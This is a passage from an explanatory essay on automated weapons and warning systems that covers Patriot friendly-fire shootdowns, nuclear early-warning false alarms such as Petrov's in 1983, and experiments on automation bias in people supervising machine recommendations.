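There had been warnings about false tracks before the invasion. Riggs had watched soldiers in Kuwait prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report he cites says a battery in Jordan also had trouble with false tracks before the war, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

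Later events suggest that a short check could have saved White. A battery about 100 miles further south saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in his flight change to a missile on its screen. Its officers had orders to launch, Riggs's sources said, but they first examined the flight data, which could show whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and did not fire. The following day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. The sources believed that the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

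### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that US and allied batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The batteries did not fire at another six missiles because of where the computer predicted they would land, according to a US military spokeswoman cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Arms Control Association noted that the Army's history did not fully explain why Patriot had failed to target several other missiles.

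Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, for a fratricide rate of 18%. *Machine Failing* gives three friendly fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, but this includes the F-16, which Patriot never fired at.

Patriot's error rate is much lower when the count includes every aircraft it could have shot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. The Defense Science Board puts this at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, so the board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If each unit had observed each flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and two wrong shots would be fewer than one per million.

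Both figures fairly describe the same system. As with the lists of suspected militants, the gap between them comes from the low base rate, because there were only nine real targets among millions of observations.

No commander wanted Patriot to shoot at aircraft in this war. The Defense Science Board says Patriot's role was to defend against ballistic missiles, with no assigned role against aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Removing this self-defence role would have spared the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

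### When automatic mode is the right choice

The batteries had gone to Iraq prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which operators who had to approve every shot could fall behind. But the attacks were light, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

Suppose automatic mode lets 5% of enemy missiles through and shoots at one friendly flight in 20,000, which is close to the rate in Iraq. With human approval, the system shoots at one friendly flight in 200,000, but it lets through 6% of missiles when they arrive one at a time and 30% when they arrive in large numbers. Everything in this table is made up except the numbers of missiles and flights in Iraq.

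| Situation | Mode | Missiles that get through | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass attack: 200 missiles, 500 friendly flights | Automatic | 10 | 0.025 |
| Mass attack: 200 missiles, 500 friendly flights | Human approval | 60 | 0.0025 |
| Iraq: 9 missiles, 41,000 friendly flights | Automatic | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| Iraq: 9 missiles, 41,000 friendly flights | Human approval | 0.54 | 0.205 |

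Automatic mode stops 50 more missiles in the mass attack with almost no risk to friendly aircraft, but in Iraq it stops an average of only 0.1 more missiles and shoots down nearly two friendly aircraft.

The choice also depends on how much harm a missile would do. Let $k$ be the harm from one missile that gets through, measured in lost aircraft. With $M$ missiles and $F$ friendly flights, automatic mode is better when

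$$k\,M\,(m_H-m_A) > F\,(f_A-f_H)$$

where $m$ is the share of missiles that get through, $f$ is the share of friendly flights shot down, and $A$ and $H$ stand for automatic mode and human approval. With the numbers for Iraq, $k$ has to be more than about 20. That is a high bar for an ordinary warhead that might land in the sand, but American commanders feared chemical weapons, and the first Iraqi missile that Patriot shot down was threatening a base with 4,000 soldiers. If human approval had let 30% of the missiles through in Iraq too, automatic mode would have been better even with $k$ equal to 1.

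So using automatic mode against ballistic missiles was not obviously reckless. The case for firing quickly at a supposed anti-radiation missile was much weaker, since such a missile mainly threatened the battery. Commanders could also have reduced wrong shots without slowing the defence much. Working IFF codes or criteria based on Iraq's actual weapons would have lowered $f_A$, and either could have done more good than switching modes.

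Somebody also needed to reconsider the setting as the war developed. A commander who had chosen automatic mode for the expected mass attack could have checked after a few days how many missiles had come and how many friendly aircraft were passing overhead. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on doctrine and training.

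### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile could easily strike before permission was given. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot fired no more interceptors in that phase of the war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

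The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had been known for years to perform poorly in exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended that air defence systems share more information and that operators have more control over Patriot's major actions. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing each aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning so that it would detect every kind of transponder failure.

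The Army also added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This is a better safeguard than standby because it requires a decision about the target rather than the launcher. If the tactical director had given the same order with Weapon Safe on, the launchers would have become ready, but the system would still have needed consent to engage.

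A later Army manual, quoted by Brookings, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically use automatic. This rule protects a friendly aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003, the computer misclassified the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles of the two types for which automatic mode is still normal. Protecting aircraft like these would require better classification or a separate check, such as Weapon Safe.

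In 2006, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley reported in 2007 that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, partly because crews had learned fixed drills that made them brittle in much the same way as the software. By 2017, the Army had added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

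### Other guns that hit the wrong thing

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles in the last seconds before impact, which leaves even less time for human approval than Patriot does. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips meant to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Some rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. This was largely a specification error. The Jarrett's crew wanted to stop missiles, but chaff also met the gun's criteria, and its settings allowed it to fire with a friendly ship in the way.

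In a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still in range. This was mainly an operator's mistake, but the gun's criteria contributed because they did not exclude the aircraft in front of the target.

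In the deadliest of these accidents, in October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatla and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suspected the gun's computer, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, so this was probably not a specification error. If the inquiry was right, better targeting criteria would not have saved anyone, because the gun was not following them when it fired.

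## Overruling a false alarm: human operators in nuclear early warning

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most and almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. People who watch for nuclear missiles have usually had a few more minutes and some other evidence, and so far none of their false alarms has led to a launch. These alarms are the best-known cases of people overruling a machine. Several were also specification errors, because the sensors worked but the signs used to identify a missile attack also fitted the moon, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket.

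### Why the US wanted two kinds of sensor

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked. Satellites could detect the infrared light of a missile's burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, while one from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

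Most of the data went to NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup post in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

Heat and radar echoes are different physical signs, so an error in one sensor is unlikely to appear in the other. If, as a hypothetical example, the satellites and the radars each gave a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, each would give one about every six weeks. If their errors were independent, both would give one in the same hour only about once in 114 years.

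The benefit disappears if the two sensors share a weak point. If both sets of data pass through a computer that generates a false attack warning once in 10,000 hours, the crew will see one about every 14 months, and both sensors will seem to confirm it. The Patriot batteries that "confirmed" each other's false missile track in 2003 had a similar problem.

Waiting for agreement also has drawbacks. If each sensor detects 95% of real attacks, both will detect only about 90% of them, and waiting for the radar to confirm an attack uses up minutes that the president may need.

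The satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also react to other sources of infrared light. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers. Nobody had ever called a "missile attack conference", which brings in the president.

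One of the four false alarms came on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told the White House in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that a West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom said the phone call about the alarm made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

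### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule, Greenland, set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time. The radar had begun initial operations only four days earlier, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study. Time's *Television Actuals* describes more than a hundred unknown objects on NORAD's screens, apparently crossing the pole towards the United States.

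The radar's pulses had bounced off the rising moon. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer, which should have predicted points of impact for missiles, predicted none. The timing was also odd, because the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower of the radar's two fan-shaped beams to the upper one. A missile would have completed about half its flight in that time. Time's *Science* adds that Brainerd Holmes, the engineer in charge of the project, recognised the cause from a description over the telephone.

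*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats a popular version of the story in which the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Ray's account does not include that figure. If it is correct, it shows that a machine's stated confidence is worth little when the true cause is missing from its list of possibilities.

The Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but this requirement did not cover radar echoes from the moon. Engineers stopped those echoes from entering the computer, but then electrical interference from vehicles near the radar caused more alarms, and after that satellites did. The engineers corrected each problem only after it had caused an alarm.

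### A test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. NORAD was using a simulated attack to test its computers, and the data had somehow reached the live display. Press reports blamed somebody for loading the wrong tape. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion and quotes NORAD's commander, who admitted that nobody could reproduce the "precise mode of failure".

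The simulation looked like a real attack because it was a training scenario. Wright notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that the display matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. An officer checking only for an implausible number of missiles would have found nothing wrong.

Officers recognized the error from the sensor data. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays a report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed nothing either, although NORAD's display had more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November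 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

By then, ten fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, the latter without the president. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had an interest in playing the incident down, but his report was secret and addressed to the president, who could have checked it.

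Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterward, it got a test facility outside the mountain.

### The chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

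The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup post's showed 9,000. Nobody had time to act. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, where nobody saw any launches. SAC's duty officer still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because he had instructions to do so at any sign of an attack.

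Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern an attack would produce, and the numbers differed from post to post. At one point, the Pentagon's display showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

The last part of the incident was itself a small specification error. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for such a conference also required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The duty officer's call had set off another alert measure, much as the order to ready the Patriot launchers set off a shot.

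On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. A program that NORAD had installed to catch the error missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Several of the later fixes gave people better evidence. NORAD got a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts, which it could not see before. The line-check message no longer looked like an attack warning. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), set out new rules under which SAC had to wait for NORAD to express confidence in its system or for data directly from the sensors. According to a paper attached to *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski), a permanent telephone link between the centres was meant to allow "even more prompt override" of false computer warnings. GAO told Congress in 1985 that correcting the 46-cent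 chip and the testing problems had cost more than $16 million.

In a well-known story, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski, so its details may not be exact.

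### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to check warnings from a satellite system that the Soviet Union had put into service that year. An alarm reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. About 120 technicians and officers looked up at his command post, according to the Sun Journal, and he shouted at them to get back to work.

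Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) reconstructed the probable cause of the false alarm in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The satellite was watching the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from a very low angle, so that missiles would appear against black space instead of the bright earth. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite lined up. High clouds over Montana probably acted as mirrors and reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, which was built to detect the light of a rocket motor. The Soviet Union later used another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

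Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" to interviewers, but he also had reasons. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reported that his training had taught him to expect an all-out attack and that he did not fully trust the new system.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* adds that ground radars showed no missiles. This was weak evidence so early on, because the radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. The missiles' flight would have taken about 30 minutes, so the radars would have shown nothing five minutes into a real attack.

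The argument about numbers was much stronger, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let $A$ be a real attack that night and $F$ a false alarm. Once the screen shows five missiles, the odds of an attack are

$$\frac{P(A\mid 5)}{P(F\mid 5)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(5\mid A)}{P(5\mid F)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common attacks and false alarms are, as in the base-rate calculation for target lists. The second compares how likely each is to produce a count of about five.

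Suppose the chance of an American attack on a tense night is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm from an immature system is 1 in 100. An alarm alone then gives odds of 1 to 100 that the attack is real, or about a 1% chance. Now suppose that 2% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of false alarms would show so few. The small number of missiles then multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, which lowers them to 1 to 2,500.

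| Made-up case | Chance of attack after the alarm | After the count |
|---|---|---|
| Tense night, new system, five missiles | 1% | 0.04% |
| War seems close (1 in 100 a night), new system, five missiles | 50% | 3.8% |
| Tense night, mature system (false alarm 1 night in 10,000), five missiles | 50% | 3.8% |
| Tense night, new system, hundreds of missiles | 1% | 1.9% |

In the bottom row, 98% of real attacks and half of false alarms involve hundreds of missiles, so a warning showing hundreds slightly raises the probability that the attack is real. Petrov's argument therefore would not have helped NORAD in November 1979.

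Petrov's prior was also open to dispute. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike in 1983. If one of them had been on duty instead of Petrov, his view might have been closer to the second row.

The 2% is the weakest number in the calculation. An enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, and Soviet planners worried about that kind of attack. If 20% of attacks began this way, the chance in the top row would be 0.4%, which is ten times higher but still small. Missiles from Montana would also have been slow for a surprise attack on the Kremlin.

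A 4% chance of an attack would be frightening but would not justify reporting one as certain. If Petrov dismissed a real attack as a false alarm, the radars could reveal the mistake with perhaps 15 minutes left, but if he confirmed a false alarm, leaders who expected an attack might order an irreversible launch.

### One rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts that Russian radars detected it and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. In the usual version, Yeltsin activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. Officers followed the rocket for several minutes and concluded that it was not heading for Russia.

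The radars correctly detected the rocket. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but like the analyst's note about the school in Minab, the notice never reached the people who needed it.

Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was less reassuring in 1995 than in 1983, because there was only one rocket. Military planners had long considered that an attack might begin with a single submarine-launched missile, whose nuclear warhead would explode high in the atmosphere and blind the radars. The rocket's path therefore mattered more.

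### What made overruling possible

The operators did not all rely on the same kind of evidence.

| Alarm | Did other sensors contradict it in time? | Was the report itself odd? | Reason to distrust the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | No; NORAD had no warning satellites yet | Yes: no impact points | Yes: days old |
| Test data, 1979 | Yes: satellites and radars silent | Not the attack pattern | Some: computers new that year |
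| Failed chip, 3 June 1980 | Yes: satellites and radars silent | Yes: random numbers | Yes: brief false alarm the week before |
| Sunlight, 1983 | No: too early for radar | Yes: only five missiles | Yes: new that year |
| Research rocket, 1995 | Not needed: the radar track itself settled it | Yes: one rocket, heading elsewhere | Little |

Independent sensors settled whether an attack was real only in 1979 and 1980, and even then it mattered how their data reached the command posts. The false attacks came from NORAD's own computers and would have looked the same whatever the sensors detected. Officers elsewhere could compare them with sensor data because the satellites and one type of radar also reported directly to their command posts. The older radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. If every sensor had done so, SAC's staff would have had only what NORAD told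 them by telephone to set against the numbers on their screen.

In 1960 and 1983, it helped that operators knew the warning systems were immature, but this can't be a lasting safeguard. A better system gives fewer false alarms, so operators have more reason to believe the next one. In the made-up calculation, cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to 50%. A good system should do this, but it also makes the rare false alarm harder to recognise.

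In all five cases, the people involved had at least a few minutes, and no alarm led automatically to a launch. *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a State Department memo, compared NORAD's computer to a burglar alarm with no direct role in decisions to retaliate. In the terms used for Patriot, the system was in semi-automatic mode.

A low prior chance of attack also helped operators dismiss false alarms, but they cannot rely on it in a crisis. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents in *The Limits of Safety*, argued that the same false alarms could have turned out worse during a serious confrontation or a Soviet missile test. The National Security Archive's 2012 account summarises his argument.

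The Soviet Union later weakened the barrier between warning and launch. Its Perimeter system, from the 1980s, could start a semi-automatic strike if conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership occurred together. A few officers in a bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit orders to the missiles in their silos. Perimeter was meant to deter an attack on the leadership. It arguably also gave leaders less reason to react quickly to an early alarm, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But the officers in the bunker might have had nobody left to ask whether the conditions really indicated an attack.

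### What Petrov's story leaves out

Petrov's centre checked warnings before they went to the main early warning command. He did not control any missiles, and the political and military leadership would have made any decision to launch. The popular lesson that one man disobeyed a machine and prevented a nuclear war leaves out these later steps. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov later described calls from officers there asking for more information.

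Accounts also differ on what he did. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", while Smithsonian Magazine reports that he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The second version seems more plausible if the General Staff was already calling him. In that case, he was doing his job by judging the warning, though he had to contradict the system under extreme pressure. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors might still have noticed that the system had reported only five missiles, or they might have trusted his judgment because assessing warnings was his job.

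Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too early. An officer who had watched that happen might hesitate to overrule an alarm.

The known cases are also a biased sample. They are false alarms that people caught, so they cannot show how often people would catch one. If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians to describe it. Governments hid some near misses, and the public did not learn of the incident of 28 May 1980 for about three decades.

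The record of false alarms also doesn't show whether operators would recognise a real attack. None has ever occurred, so an operator who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would have been right every time. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater praised the officers for recognising bad data, but wondered whether they could have dealt with a real attack that came just after a stream of errors. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

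Operators can lose trust in a noisy system. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* describes a 1958 test of the Arctic radar line used to detect Soviet bombers. One type of radar set off about 9,750 alarms, and the testers judged only 14% of them genuine. Another gave up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators stopped believing it. The Patriot crew that shot down Lieutenant White lost trust in the same way, and would probably have been just as suspicious of real missiles.

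Officials and auditors disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO added that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments can both be true, because starting bomber engines is several steps short of a launch, but an opponent who sees the bombers preparing may begin its own preparations. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters later asked whether each side's precautions could set off the other's, a US official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

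### Promises of human control

Some nuclear powers have since publicly promised to keep people in charge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action.

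None of these is a treaty with inspections, and outsiders would find it very hard to check what software a command centre uses. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 pledges also cover the actions that inform it, which ought to include early warning.

That difference would have mattered in 1980. A president with only NORAD's processed numbers and three to seven minutes to decide would have had full control of the decision, but could still have ordered retaliation for a nonexistent attack because of a faulty chip. If AI software now combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, it could become a similar shared point of failure. A promise of human control would do more to prevent this if it also guaranteed that officers could see data from at least two kinds of sensor without going through the software.

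## What a supervisor needs in order to correct a machine

Petrov had a reason to doubt his alarm and a few minutes to think about it. An officer who approves targets from a screen may have neither, and approval can then become a formality. Comparing the share of wrong recommendations the officer rejects, $d$, with the share of correct ones the officer rejects, $a$, helps show whether this has happened. If $d$ equals $a$, the officer is no better than chance at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. A useful supervisor has a $d$ far above $a$.

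Several effects of automation lower $d$. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also stop watching a system closely when it works very reliably, and they lose skill at tasks they no longer do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away an operator's daily practice but leaves the operator to handle the rare, difficult moments. A guard who has spent a year approving a gun's targets, without ever picking one out himself, may be slow to notice that the system has misclassified a hoe as a rifle.

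### Students, gauges and a faulty assistant

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons at points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when to press a button. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

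Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

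Even so, the aid helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it introduced but caused a larger number of others.

A follow-up with 144 students tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and putting the word "Verify" on the screen made no detectable difference. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. An army should therefore not assume that a second signature or a reminder on the approval screen will work as a safeguard.

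Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traced both problems to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The review found it in experts as well as novices. A supervisor who also answers the radio and writes the log is likely to neglect the machine, because it seems to need the least supervision.

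### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who defended Directive 3000.09. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

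People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it. But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants had also got an average of only 2.65 of five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own judgment.

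Future officers did better than the public on the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched about 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

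Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the young people from the public hardly distinguished between the two. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training was the cause, and the two surveys were three years apart. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and a supervisor six hours into a night shift may behave differently from a cadet taking a 12-minute survey.

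### When there is nothing to check against

The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide to wing and tail shapes. Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had no such reference. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which it had been, heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

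When the robot disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their answers were right. When it agreed, they became more confident, although its agreement carried no information. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task tested memory and did not imitate real targeting. But an officer who sees a name and a score without the evidence behind them is in a similar position, and doubting the machine would not help much because the officer could not check whether it was right.

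Whether the adviser is a machine or a person may not matter much. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a study with a co-author from Britain's defence laboratory, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, and gave them hints, half of which were wrong. Hints from an AI and from humans had much the same effect. On average, people followed 30.3 of the 40 correct hints and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, so in the terms above, $d$ was 57% and $a$ was 24%. They rejected more than half of the wrong hints, but they were right 66% of the time, about the same as people in an earlier study who had no hints.

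Police officers can err the other way. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, tested how Dutch officers respond to a predictive policing system. According to ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), the officers trusted it only when it confirmed what they already thought. Lee (2025), in *Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?*, had American officers estimate young offenders' risk of rearrest before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Only Black officers significantly lowered their estimates afterwards. The same output can therefore affect supervisors differently, and an army that tested a system with only one group would miss this.

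### Explanations, delays and deciding first

There is only weak evidence so far that a machine that explains itself is easier to correct, as many designers hope. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch officers' trust. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids to judgment and found that written and visual explanations produced only small, statistically insignificant improvements. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. An explanation drawn from the same data as the recommendation can also be wrong in the same way. "He changes phones often" explains why a man is on a list, but does not let an officer check whether he is a fighter.

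Another popular idea is to force people to wait before they approve. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* offers indirect evidence on this. People under more time pressure did not accept more of the system's errors, so relaxing the pressure might not have helped them reject more, at least in that task. Locking the "approve" button for a while is useful only if the officer has other information to check in that time.

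Having people decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people's performance dropped steeply whenever the AI was wrong, and it cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide first. However, Holbrook's participants also decided first and still gave way more than half the time. Deciding first probably helps most when the decision rests on good evidence and somebody records it. If the officer and the machine then disagree, the case could go to a third person.

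### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose one officer has to review 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, with 90 minutes set aside for meals, breaks and handovers. That leaves 102 seconds for each. In that time the officer could spot coordinates in the wrong town, but probably not a label that has been out of date for ten years.

To catch the outdated label, the officer has to consult at least one independent source, such as a recent image or someone who knows the site. If each check takes 15 minutes, the officer can do 34 in a shift, or 11% of the 300 recommendations. Checking all of them would take nine officers.

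Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $d$ the share of errors that a check reveals, $T$ the working minutes in a shift and $c$ the minutes per check. If the officer picks cases at random and has more recommendations than time to check them, the number of errors caught is

$$\frac{e\,d\,T}{c}$$

The formula does not include the number of recommendations. With $e$ at 10% and $d$ at 90%, the officer catches about three errors a shift however many recommendations arrive. The table assumes that the officer approves every unchecked recommendation, and all its numbers are made up.

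| Recommendations per shift | Wrong | Caught | Approved in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 30 | 3.1 | 26.9 |
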